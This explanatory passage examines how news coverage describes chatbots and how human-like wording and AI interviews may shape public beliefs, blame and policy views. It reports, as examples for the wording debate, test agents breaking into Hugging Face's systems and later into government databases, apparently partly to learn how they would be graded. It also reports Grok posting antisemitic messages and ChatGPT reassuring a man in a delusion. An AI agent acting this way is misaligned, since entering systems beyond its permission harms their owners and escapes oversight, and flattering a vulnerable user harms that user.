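# How journalists' descriptions of chatbots affect what the public believes about AI

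## What are framing, human-like wording and the "AI interview"?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best known. Journalists can write about a chatbot much as they would write about a person, or as they would write about any other software. Critics argue that the choice changes what the public believes about artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers in communication and psychology have tested parts of that argument. Here is one invented event in both styles:

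- Human-like: "Dr. A.I. tried to help people with colds, but it made a mistake and recommended a dangerous home cure."
- Machine-like: "Dr. A.I., a program that the company Health A.I. designed to give medical advice, generated a recommendation for a dangerous home cure for colds."

The two sentences condense a story that linguists and psychologists at the University of South Carolina wrote for an experiment reported in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). Both describe the same product giving the same bad advice, but they differ in grammar and in who is mentioned. In the human-like sentence, the program tries, errs and recommends, so it seems to have an aim that it failed to reach, and the company is absent. In the machine-like sentence, a company designed something and the program generated text.

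Human-like wording describes an AI system as if it were a person ("ChatGPT thinks"). Machine-like wording describes it as software that people build and use. Experimenters often study just one kind of human-like wording, called agentive wording, which presents the AI as the one performing an action, whether or not it mentions thoughts or feelings. For example, "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors" to spot early cancers is agentive, while "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" credits the doctors.

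### Framing

Framing means presenting a subject so that some features stand out, which may change how people judge it. Media researchers usually start from the definition in *Framing*, by the political communication scholar Entman (1993), that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which treated certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned them and commended US support for the other side.

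Entman considered what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. In the case of Dr. A.I., the human-like sentence gives readers a cause for the harm (the machine's mistake) but no company to hold responsible. They could still work out that somebody built the machine, but Entman argued that most people don't make that effort on most subjects.

The most famous evidence that wording alone can change a judgment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400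 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option.

The two psychologists explained the swing by the way people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less than the one before, so saving 200 feels worth more than a third of saving 600. Each further death also adds a little less, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than two-thirds of 600 deaths. With v for the felt value of an outcome:

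v(200) > ⅓ · v(600), but v(−400) < ⅔ · v(−600)

When the options are described with the word "saved", people judge them on the gains side of the curve, where the sure option looks better, but when the word is "die", they judge them on the losses side, where the gamble looks better.

The explanation for this result depends on gains and losses. A verb like "thinks" involves neither, so the result doesn't prove that writing "the chatbot thinks" changes minds as well. A closer precedent is an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, which the South Carolina researchers describe. Participants read about a restaurant accident in which either Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Those who read the version with Mrs. Smith as the doer blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage. The grammar of who did what can therefore affect how readers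 assign blame, but whether it has an effect when the doer is software has to be tested separately.

### Changing the words or changing the facts

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) distinguished two things that researchers had both been calling framing. In equivalence framing (he writes "equivalency"), the versions are logically the same and only the words differ, as with 95 percent employment and 5 percent unemployment. The disease problem is an example of this kind. In emphasis framing, the versions stress different considerations, all possibly relevant. For example, people may judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently when a story presents it as a matter of free speech than when it presents it as a matter of public safety.

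Experiments on AI coverage differ in whether all readers get the same facts. Some describe the same event in either human-like or machine-like wording. Others compare risk framing (stories that stress the dangers of AI) with benefit framing (stories that stress its advantages), so readers learn different things. This difference affects how to interpret a result. If a story about AI errors in hospitals makes people warier, they may have learned something and adjusted sensibly. But if only the verbs differ, a change of opinion looks more like a quirk in how readers respond to wording.

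Human-like wording fits the category of equivalence framing only roughly, though. Druckman accepts reworded questions as equivalent only if someone can show that the wordings mean the same thing. In one of his examples, from surveys in the 1970s, 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Most people would agree that these two wordings mean the same thing. It is less clear that "tried to give accurate advice" means the same as "a company designed it to give accurate advice", because the first implies that the program has an aim and the second adds that a company set it. Most experiments on AI wording contain small differences like this, and a strict reader could class some of them as emphasis framing.

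A more charitable account of why wording affects people is that they draw sensible inferences from it. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by the political scientists Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, summarises this as "information leakage": speakers choose their words for reasons, and listeners know this. Sports analysts talk about a good team's win rate and a bad team's loss rate, so a listener can learn something about the team from which rate they mention. Similarly, someone who reads that a chatbot "decided" to do something may infer that the reporter had grounds for the word. If the word is misleading, the reader has still reasoned well, and any fault lies with whoever chose it.

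### Why people see minds in machines

Human-like wording is a feature of a text, while anthropomorphism is the act of attributing human qualities, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. One can occur without the other. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, built a program that rates how human a sentence makes its subject sound. One of the news sentences it rated highly begins "Large language models don't actually think". The journalist was denying that the systems have minds, but used wording that could also describe a person.

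Cheng and her co-authors use a definition of anthropomorphism with three components: crediting a thing with the ability to feel, to act on its surroundings, and to think and hold beliefs. People can grant one without the others, for example by believing that a chatbot pursues its own aims but cannot feel hurt. Researchers therefore measure perceived agency (how far people think a system acts on its own aims and decisions) separately from mind attribution (crediting it with mental states such as beliefs, feelings or consciousness).

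The standard account of why people anthropomorphise is *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. It proposes three causes, whose strength varies with the person and situation.

**Knowledge of humans comes to mind first.** People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, lists eyes and a voice as traits that can trigger this. Fluent language is an even stronger cue, since until recently only people produced it.

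**People want to understand and predict the things they encounter.** The theory calls this effectance motivation. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, explains that this motivation grows when a thing behaves unpredictably and when predicting it matters. Few people can say why a chatbot gave one answer and not another, so "it misunderstood me" gives them at least a usable guess.

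**People want company.** Someone short of human contact has more reason to find it elsewhere.

The theory was not about news, but it implies that a story's wording should influence readers less if they already understand how AI works, because readers without that understanding have to rely more on the picture the wording gives them. The South Carolina researchers compare experience with AI to an inoculation.

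People also anthropomorphise computers without any help from journalists. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a person typed and turning them into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it and knew it was a program, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

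Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report the view of the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with current systems. Freire and colleagues reply that lasting longer does not make the impression any better founded. For research on the press, the ELIZA effect is mainly a complication, because a person who believes that chatbots have feelings may have got the idea from a newspaper or from talking to a chatbot. Researchers can isolate the newspaper's influence only by comparing people who read different texts.

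### What a chatbot is, and what an AI interview is

Today's chatbots run on large language models. A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its maker sets by training it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The trained model can continue almost any kind of writing in almost any voice. The maker then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies, and usually adds standing instructions, so that it answers as one consistent character that is helpful and polite, has a name and uses the word "I". What a chatbot writes about its own feelings therefore depends on the human writing it was trained on and on its maker's decisions about the character.

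None of this shows whether a particular human-like verb is wrong. Freire and colleagues argue for judging capacities one at a time. They accept that some AI systems pursue goals that people set and act with some independence, but deny that this alone implies human intentions or moral responsibility. So "the chatbot booked the flight" may be a fair report where "the chatbot wanted to please her" is not.

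An AI interview is a news item in which a journalist questions a chatbot and presents its replies as those of a source or personality. For example, a reporter might ask a chatbot whether it fears being switched off and print the answer in quotation marks under its name. Asking five chatbots the same question to show how their makers trained them to respond would not count, because the replies appear as samples of a product. The distinction isn't always clear, and a single article can do both.

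People confuse the AI interview with two other practices. Some newsrooms use AI as a tool to write or edit news on any subject, and some people use chatbots to look up news and read the replies without a journalist in between. Surveys on whether the public trusts AI-written articles, or on how many people get their headlines from ChatGPT, don't measure how an AI interview affects its readers.

The AI interview also differs from human-like wording in an ordinary report, where the journalist chooses the verbs. In an interview, much of the human-like language is the chatbot's first-person output, which the journalist decides to treat as testimony.

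### From the newsroom to a policy preference

The critics' argument is a chain, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What has to be true | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom to text | Journalists choose human-like wording or AI interviews often enough to matter | Content analysis: systematic coding of many texts, by hand or by computer, to measure how often something appears |
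| Text to belief | Readers come to see more agency or more of a mind in AI than they otherwise would | Framing experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their answers |
| Belief to attitude | Those beliefs change whom or what readers trust, fear or blame | Experiments and surveys that measure both |
| Attitude to policy preference | The changed attitudes lead readers to favour different rules for AI | Experiments and surveys with questions about policy |

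Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the next. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text, the first link, does not show that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on what readers already think as well as on the text.

Sahn and colleagues found that wording affected people's emotions but made little difference to their support for a policy. In January 2020 they surveyed 3,510 American adults about four problems, including access to hospitals. Some respondents read that 80 percent of Americans live close enough to a hospital for emergency care, and others that 20 percent live too far away. Averaged over all four problems, the negative versions made people angrier by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and more worried by 0.47. They had a smaller effect, 0.28 points, on how high a priority people thought the problem should be for government. For hospital access alone,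 anger rose by only 0.35 points. Separate groups read about a policy to fix the problem, described either as increasing the good outcome or as reducing the bad one. Support was almost identical. Both versions also included the policy's cost and other details, which may have drawn attention away from the wording. Still, measuring only anger would have given a misleading picture of the effect on policy support.

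Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from experiments in which people read a single article, since news readers see human-like and machine-like descriptions of the same products in the same week.

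An effect can shrink quickly when it depends on several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-like wording raises perceived agency by 0.3 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived agency raises fear by 0.3, and that each standard deviation of fear raises support for regulation by 0.3. If the wording works only through this route, it raises support for regulation by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. An experimenter would need more than 20,000 readers in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. With a few hundred readers, an experimenter could easily detect the change in belief but could not tell whether policy views changed as a result.

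## What do critics object to, and what do they want journalists to write instead?

People who object to human-like coverage of AI usually make several complaints at once. Taken separately, they amount to six claims that a researcher could test:

1. Journalists often describe chatbots in human terms.
2. This leads readers to credit chatbots with minds, or with abilities, that chatbots lack.
3. It leads readers to trust chatbots too much.
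4. It makes AI look more dangerous than it is, and draws attention away from harms it already causes.
5. It takes blame off the companies that make the products.
6. It pushes the public and lawmakers towards the wrong rules.

Critics also object when journalists quote chatbots as if they were sources, but that complaint is about AI interviews, on which there is separate evidence.

### Minds and abilities

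Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that human-like wording "permeates the public discussion" and that the media have largely let the companies selling AI set the terms. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Inie studies computing at the IT University of Copenhagen. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make the same complaint in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. They list five headlines, including "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself." They suggest that frightening headlines attract readers, that some reporters don't know better, and that many people repeat the way developers talk. Five examples can't establish how common such headlines are, which would take a count that also includes the stories nobody complains about.

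Critics objected to describing software as if it had a mind long before today's chatbots. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised his colleagues to rename the code "G0034" and see if they could still convince anyone. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, a program outscores people on it, and a newspaper prints "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". A reporter who repeats the test's name in good faith can still mislead readers, because a high score on one test doesn't show that a program has the general skill. Freire and colleagues report that Mitchell would replace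 "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that the system's output contains the answer.

The philosophers Arleen Salles, Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco argued in 2020 that AI researchers' own language is full of anthropomorphism. Adriana Placani, also a philosopher, argued in 2024 that anthropomorphism is a form of hype, because it inflates what systems can do, and also a fallacy, because it skews moral judgments about responsibility and trust. More recently, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni have written about "strategic polysemy", in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). The phrase refers to terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" having both a narrow technical meaning and an everyday human one. A company can then advertise with the everyday meaning and fall back on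 the technical one when someone objects.

Readers' beliefs about a chatbot's mind and about its abilities need separate tests, because a reader could wrongly believe that a chatbot feels guilty and also underrate how well it writes code. Some of the critics' own vocabulary may encourage readers to underrate chatbots. The technology columnist Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, calls chatbots "autocomplete machines". The media critic Parker Molloy, in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, writes that nobody would pay $20 a month for "a sophisticated autocomplete". "Autocomplete" fairly describes how a language model produces text, but not how good that text is.

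Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in September 2026 that any definition of "think" must be flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). He was referring to a solution that OpenAI's models had found to a famous problem, a claim that Landymore calls "fraught with controversy". Ball has an obvious interest in how people describe OpenAI's products, but outsiders can check a proof. In January 2026, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, writing for EPIC, had said that evidence did not support the industry's claims that its systems are capable and autonomous. They cited a report that 95 percent of AI pilot projects in businesses had produced no return. That could still be a fair point about business software, but as a general judgment of AI's ability it was out of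 date within months.

The objection to describing chatbots as if they had minds has a different weakness, since readers may not take the words literally. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an Associated Press film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. People routinely use mental words "without literal commitment", he wrote. But everyone knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, while people disagree about what goes on inside a chatbot. Experiments can test how readers interpret these words.

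### Trust and fear

Inie and Bender published the academic version of their case, written with Zukerman, in *First Monday* in 2026. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, summarises the risks they see in human-like wording. People may rely on a chatbot for things nobody designed it to do, such as giving ethical advice. They may assume that a system that writes well must also know about medicine. They may not know whom to hold responsible for bad advice, and some groups may be harmed more than others. Bender and Inie worry most about people prone to delusions. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji add that readers may weigh a chatbot's replies as if they came from someone with empathy and a sense of responsibility.

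To show that human-like wording makes people trust a chatbot too much, researchers need to know how reliable the chatbot is, as well as how much people trust it. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 percent of health questions correctly. Wording that raises readers' estimate of that figure from 50 to 70 percent brings them closer to the truth, while wording that raises it from 80 to 95 percent makes them trust the chatbot too much.

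The complaint about fear has two parts, exaggeration and distraction. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, argues that attributing human motives to machines can inflate the threat they seem to pose. Molloy argues that talk of sentient AI distracts from documented harms such as privacy violations, biased algorithms and the environmental cost of training models. EPIC's writers make nearly the same argument about superintelligence.

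The claims that these stories exaggerate the danger of AI and that they distract from other harms are both hard to test. Judging whether a story exaggerates the danger requires knowing how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. The distraction claim is easier to test, but it assumes that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that concern about one harm reduces concern about another. A reader frightened by a headline about AI blackmail could also become more interested in what the companies do with personal data. To test this, a survey would have to ask about both kinds of harm.

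The claims about trust and fear can also conflict, since it is odd for the same human-like wording to make people both rely on chatbots as they would on a friend and fear them. Both could be true if people trust a chatbot's competence but fear its intentions, taking its advice on a rash while dreading what the next model will do. Or the effect might depend on the story, so that "ChatGPT helps students" builds trust and "AI Might Let You Die" destroys it. But then human-like wording has no general effect on trust, and critics should say in advance which wording raises it and which lowers it. Otherwise they could count either a rise or a fall in trust as support.

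### Did the agents "go rogue"?

The most heated recent argument about wording is about AI agents, programs that connect a language model to other software so it can carry out tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the subtitle "Have we lost control?" and a web summary that described OpenAI's technology as having "a mind of its own". *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) collects other examples. *The Hill* reported that some of the company's agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had warned everyone. In Germany, *Der Spiegel* ran a cover titled "The Breakout" that showed green eyes in the dark and hands bending steel bars. In Publix's *Chatty antwortet, Claude denkt*, the technology journalist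 Svea Eckert recalls laughing at the cover. Eckert complains that the coverage almost entirely left out the obvious questions of what had gone wrong at OpenAI, who built the test environment, and who was responsible.

Navaroli argues against "rogue" with a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi before any adult, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The story works as an argument against dramatic vocabulary, but not against mental vocabulary such as "want" and "understand", since the child really did want to play *Roblox* and understand how the password worked.

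In September OpenAI reported further incidents in which agents that could not complete their tasks had got into outside databases, including government ones in Australia and the United States. A rogue agent is one that breaks its orders, and Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that these agents did not appear to be under any restriction that forbade this. Archer (2026) also rejects the word, but the subtitle of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, is "But they still pose risks."

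Others defend describing agents in terms of what they want. The philosophical basis for this is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means asking what a thing would believe and want if it were rational, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the thing's physics or from what its makers designed it to do. A person playing against a chess computer learns nothing useful from its circuits, so the practical method is to assume that the computer wants to win and can see the good moves. For Dennett, if that method predicts reliably and nothing simpler does as well, the mental words are justified, and there is no further hidden fact about whether the machine "really" wants to win.

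Higgins's own account of the September incidents fits this rather well. Someone who thought of the agents as wanting to finish their tasks would have expected them to look for another route when one failed, and might have closed off more routes. Shevlin has similarly warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who see only tools will picture the systems as more passive and stupid than they are. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon agrees. Hurley (2026) reports both views in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*.

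Dennett's standard also rules out some words. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face incident in which he described groups of agents as "civilizations" and wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement". Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". The word "giddy" doesn't help predict what an agent will do any better than "it kept trying" does. Even a word that helps an engineer predict what a machine will do may mislead a newspaper reader who takes it literally. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett argued that governments should outlaw AI systems that pass for people.

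Hurley found that a person's employer was a poor guide to their view, so the dispute is not simply between AI companies and their critics. For example, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also works at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to stop using words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" when they describe how agents shut down.

### Blame and policy

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". Molloy proposed "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise" instead, because xAI had written the statement, and added that nobody would print "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the argument more generally: saying that a system "decided" something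 makes it less clear who is responsible than saying that a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji think this lack of clarity suits companies facing lawsuits over suicides and homicides connected with their chatbots.

Wording could shift blame in two ways, and these complaints involve both. Readers might come to see the machine as a culprit, or they might not think of the company because the sentence leaves it out. Reporters need to change their verbs if the first explanation is right, but need only name the company if the second is. Molloy's headline names the company but still says the chatbot "posts". *The Hill* wrote "went rogue" and named OpenAI in the same sentence. If an experiment changes the verb and adds the company's name together, researchers can't tell which change made the difference.

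Critics also object to the effect of this language on policy. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for the most advanced AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, treats the speech as one example of a vocabulary that misdirects public concern and derails law. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, criticizes the industry's habit of reading intentions into whatever a model does. Salvaggio cites Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who described the Hugging Face break-in as part of the models' strategy for understanding how they would be graded. Brookings argues that anthropomorphic terms may conflict with rules that governments have already endorsed, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which emphasize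 transparency and accountability.

EPIC favors a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and make developers liable for the harm the chatbots do. Someone who thinks of agents as determined problem-solvers might instead prioritize containment and testing before release. The two policies are compatible, and an experiment could show whether wording moves people from one towards the other. But it could not show that the move was a distortion, because that depends on which policy is better. It would also reveal little about lawmakers, who hear from lobbyists and expert witnesses as well as from newspapers.

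### What the Associated Press tells reporters

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose Stylebook many American newsrooms follow, published its first guidance on covering AI in August 2023. In the agency's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir writes that journalists should avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and language that gives them human characteristics, and should remember that these systems are built by people with their own biases and aims. Most of the guidance is about reporting. Journalists should show how well a system works, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. They should check a company's statements about the power of its technology before quoting them, and should not neglect present concerns to write about far-off futures.

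The 2026 AP Stylebook expanded its chapter on AI and added an entry for "AI agent", according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). The AP defines agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises reporters to explain the specific use. So the AP accepts a term that Bender and Inie reject. In August someone asked the AP on social media to ban "hallucinate" for AI errors, arguing that the word is inaccurate and suits the industry, according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026).

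On 23 September 2026, the AP Stylebook's account on X posted, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. The AP had given the same advice in 2023, but it now justified it with a claim about what AI systems are. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements".

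Rozenshtein has a point, though it applies to some of the four verbs more than others. Few people in this dispute argue that current systems feel. "Want" is defensible on Dennett's terms, and "think" and "understand" depend on definitions that philosophers have not settled. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that a model cannot understand words because it only strings likely ones together. That describes how the model produces text, but the two sides disagree about whether a system that works this way can understand anything. Landymore, who sides with the AP, grants that there is some debate among philosophers and scientists.

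The AP, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, advised reporters to explain "what a system does, how well it performs, who built it", and whom it could affect. That advice is sound whether or not machines understand anything, so reporters don't have to settle that question.

Eckert's remedy, published in Publix, is of a different kind. Eckert spent nine months interviewing journalists at German news organisations and concluded that individual ignorance was not the main problem. Often nobody was responsible for AI coverage; one interviewee said it "has no phone number". Reporters who knew the subject had taught themselves after work, unpaid. Eckert wants newsrooms to put someone in charge of AI coverage, set aside time for learning, and move AI stories into longer formats. A list of banned verbs would do little to help editors who are short of time and have no specialist to consult.

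### Rewriting a headline

Inie, Zukerman and Bender offer the most detailed replacement vocabulary. They sort human-like wording into eight categories: the system as a thinker, the products of its thinking (such as "skills"), emotion, communication, agency, comparison with human roles (such as "tutor"), names and pronouns, and biological metaphors (such as a model that "consumes" data). In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "goal" with "success condition", and "chatbot" with "conversation simulator". They replace "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because its acronym is ugly.

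In July 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* sent subscribers a phone notification about a man who had become convinced, while using ChatGPT, that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. The chatbot reassured him when he showed signs of distress, and he later went to hospital several times with manic episodes. His mother typed "please self-report what went wrong", and ChatGPT produced a long account of its failings. In the notification, the newspaper called this "a stunning moment of self reflection" in which "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions".

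| Words in the notification | Category | What the replacement rules suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "self reflection" | Thinker | Cut it, and describe what the software computed or produced |
| "stunning moment", with its hint of remorse | Emotion | Cut it; Bender and Inie offer no substitutes here |
| "admitted" | Communication | "output text stating that" |
| "fueling a man's delusions" | Agency | Make a person or company the doer |
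| "ChatGPT" | Names and pronouns | "OpenAI's conversation simulator" |

A sentence that strictly follows the rules would be something like "After text input from the man's mother, OpenAI's conversation simulator output text describing faults in its earlier output." A looser version is "OpenAI's ChatGPT generated an apology after a man's mother prompted it to report what went wrong."

Both rewrites are better because they include the company and the mother's prompt. Once readers know that she asked for a list of errors, the list is much less stunning. They are also less likely to assume that the chatbot will try not to repeat its mistakes, as a person who admitted them usually would. An apology in one conversation does not change the model that everyone else is using, so the word "admitted" fails Dennett's standard as well as Bender and Inie's.

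The strict version is clumsy, and some readers won't realise that a "conversation simulator" is ChatGPT. Bender and Inie concede that some of their phrases are clumsy, but think that stopping to consider what the technology does is no bad thing. Both versions also drop the word "fueling", so the story no longer connects the product with the man's illness. "Fueling" is a claim about cause that doesn't imply a mind, since petrol can fuel a fire.

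The advice on agency can shift blame onto the person who was harmed. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT". The same change to a story about a chatbot feeding a man's delusions gives "a man used ChatGPT to feed his delusions". When the outcome is bad, the subject of the sentence usually needs to be the chatbot's maker, not its user. "Undesirable output" is also too vague, because it could mean an invented court case or a racial insult, and a reader would want to know which.

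Molloy would have led with "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway." That headline makes an accusation about what the company knew, so it is closer to what Druckman called emphasis framing than to a neutral rewording. The accusation needs evidence, and the *Journal* had some. In April 2025 OpenAI had said that its model was too agreeable and that it was withdrawing an update, and the man's harmful conversations took place in May. A former employee told the newspaper that the industry was trading off work on the problem against releasing new models. An editor would have to decide whether this evidence justifies "knew" and "dangerous," a question that replacing verbs alone would not have raised.

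## How often does the news describe chatbots as if they had minds?

Published counts of human-like wording in news about AI run from under one article in a hundred to almost nine in ten. Newspapers differ, but most of that range comes from what the researchers counted and what total they divided by.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) reports the low figure. The study began with 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. A search for set word patterns picked out 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models. A dependency parser, which identifies the subject and verb of each sentence, then found 2,188 sentences in those articles with a language model as the subject. After coding these sentences, the researchers judged that 742 of the articles presented the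 model as an agent, something that acts. Only 144 of those also used words for thinking or knowing, which the researchers identified with a published dictionary of mental words.

Those 144 articles are 0.8 percent of the whole collection, 8.8 percent of the articles about language models and 19 percent of the articles that presented a model as an agent. The 0.8 percent figure is the least useful for judging how reporters write, because the researchers looked for mental wording only in the articles about language models. A story about a face recognition system that "thinks" it has found a suspect would be in the collection but could not be counted among the 144.

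*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found at least one explicitly human-like claim in 23 of 49 news articles about AI (47 percent). When ambiguous claims were included, the count rose to 43 articles (88 percent). The articles came from BBC News, *The New York Times* and the technology site *The Register*, all from May and June 2023. Three students picked out the sentences that made claims and sorted them into three levels, and an academic reviewed every label and settled disagreements. "We trained the model" is not human-like. "The model learnt" is ambiguous, because an expert reads "learnt" as a technical term and a lay reader may not. "The model understands", "writes", "says" or "knows" is explicitly human-like.

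The same articles look much more restrained when their claims are counted individually. Of 756 claims, 17.2 percent were ambiguously human-like and 7.3 percent explicitly so. The average article had about 15 claims. If each claim had a 24.5 percent chance of being human-like, independently of the others, more than 98 percent of articles of that length would contain at least one. The share of articles with a human-like claim therefore rises with article length, even if reporters' habits stay the same.

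The two teams would also classify some sentences differently. "ChatGPT writes poems" is explicitly human-like on Shardlow's scale. Nguyen and Wischnewski would count ChatGPT as an agent in that sentence, but probably wouldn't count the wording as mental, since "writes" describes an action. Someone who reads 100 articles about AI could expect to find explicitly human-like wording in 47 of them by Shardlow's standard, and a language model described as thinking in about one of them by Nguyen and Wischnewski's.

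### Searching for verbs

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith, measured this directly by searching news text for verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Their study, in *Technical Communication Quarterly*, used News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They expected such pairs to be everywhere but found rather few, according to *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026).

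A verb search covers far more text than anyone could read, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But it counts some phrases that don't describe chatbots as having minds and misses some that do.

Counting how often "AI" is paired with a mental verb gives too high a figure, because many of these verbs have ordinary uses that involve no mind. "AI means fewer jobs in call centres" describes a consequence, and "AI needs data" is like "the lawn needs rain", which doesn't imply that the lawn has wishes. The Iowa researchers found many such uses when they looked at the pairs in context. "Learns" is harder to classify, because a computer scientist uses it for a program adjusting its numbers to fit data, while a reader may picture a pupil. Mackiewicz concluded that human-like wording "exists on a spectrum", so she thinks strict lists of permitted and forbidden words are a mistake and would rather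 writers thought about who their readers are.

A search for "ChatGPT" with a mental verb counts too few of these descriptions because reporters seldom repeat a product's name in every sentence. An article may name ChatGPT once and then write "the chatbot" or "it", so the search will miss a phrase like "it wanted to please her". It will also miss verbs that imply a mind without naming a mental state, such as "apologized", "refused" or "confessed". Critics complain about these verbs most, including "admitted" in the *Wall Street Journal* notification about ChatGPT and a man's delusions.

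A claim that reporters rarely describe chatbots as if they had minds also needs a comparison. Reporters use mental verbs for other things too, writing that markets fear inflation or that a phone thinks its owner is in Belgium. If they used such verbs no more often for AI than for phones, the complaint would be about English in general. A rate five times higher for AI would support the critics, even if it were still low.

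### Reading the sentences

Human coders can tell "AI needs data" from "AI needs a friend", but they don't always agree, and how much they disagree is informative.

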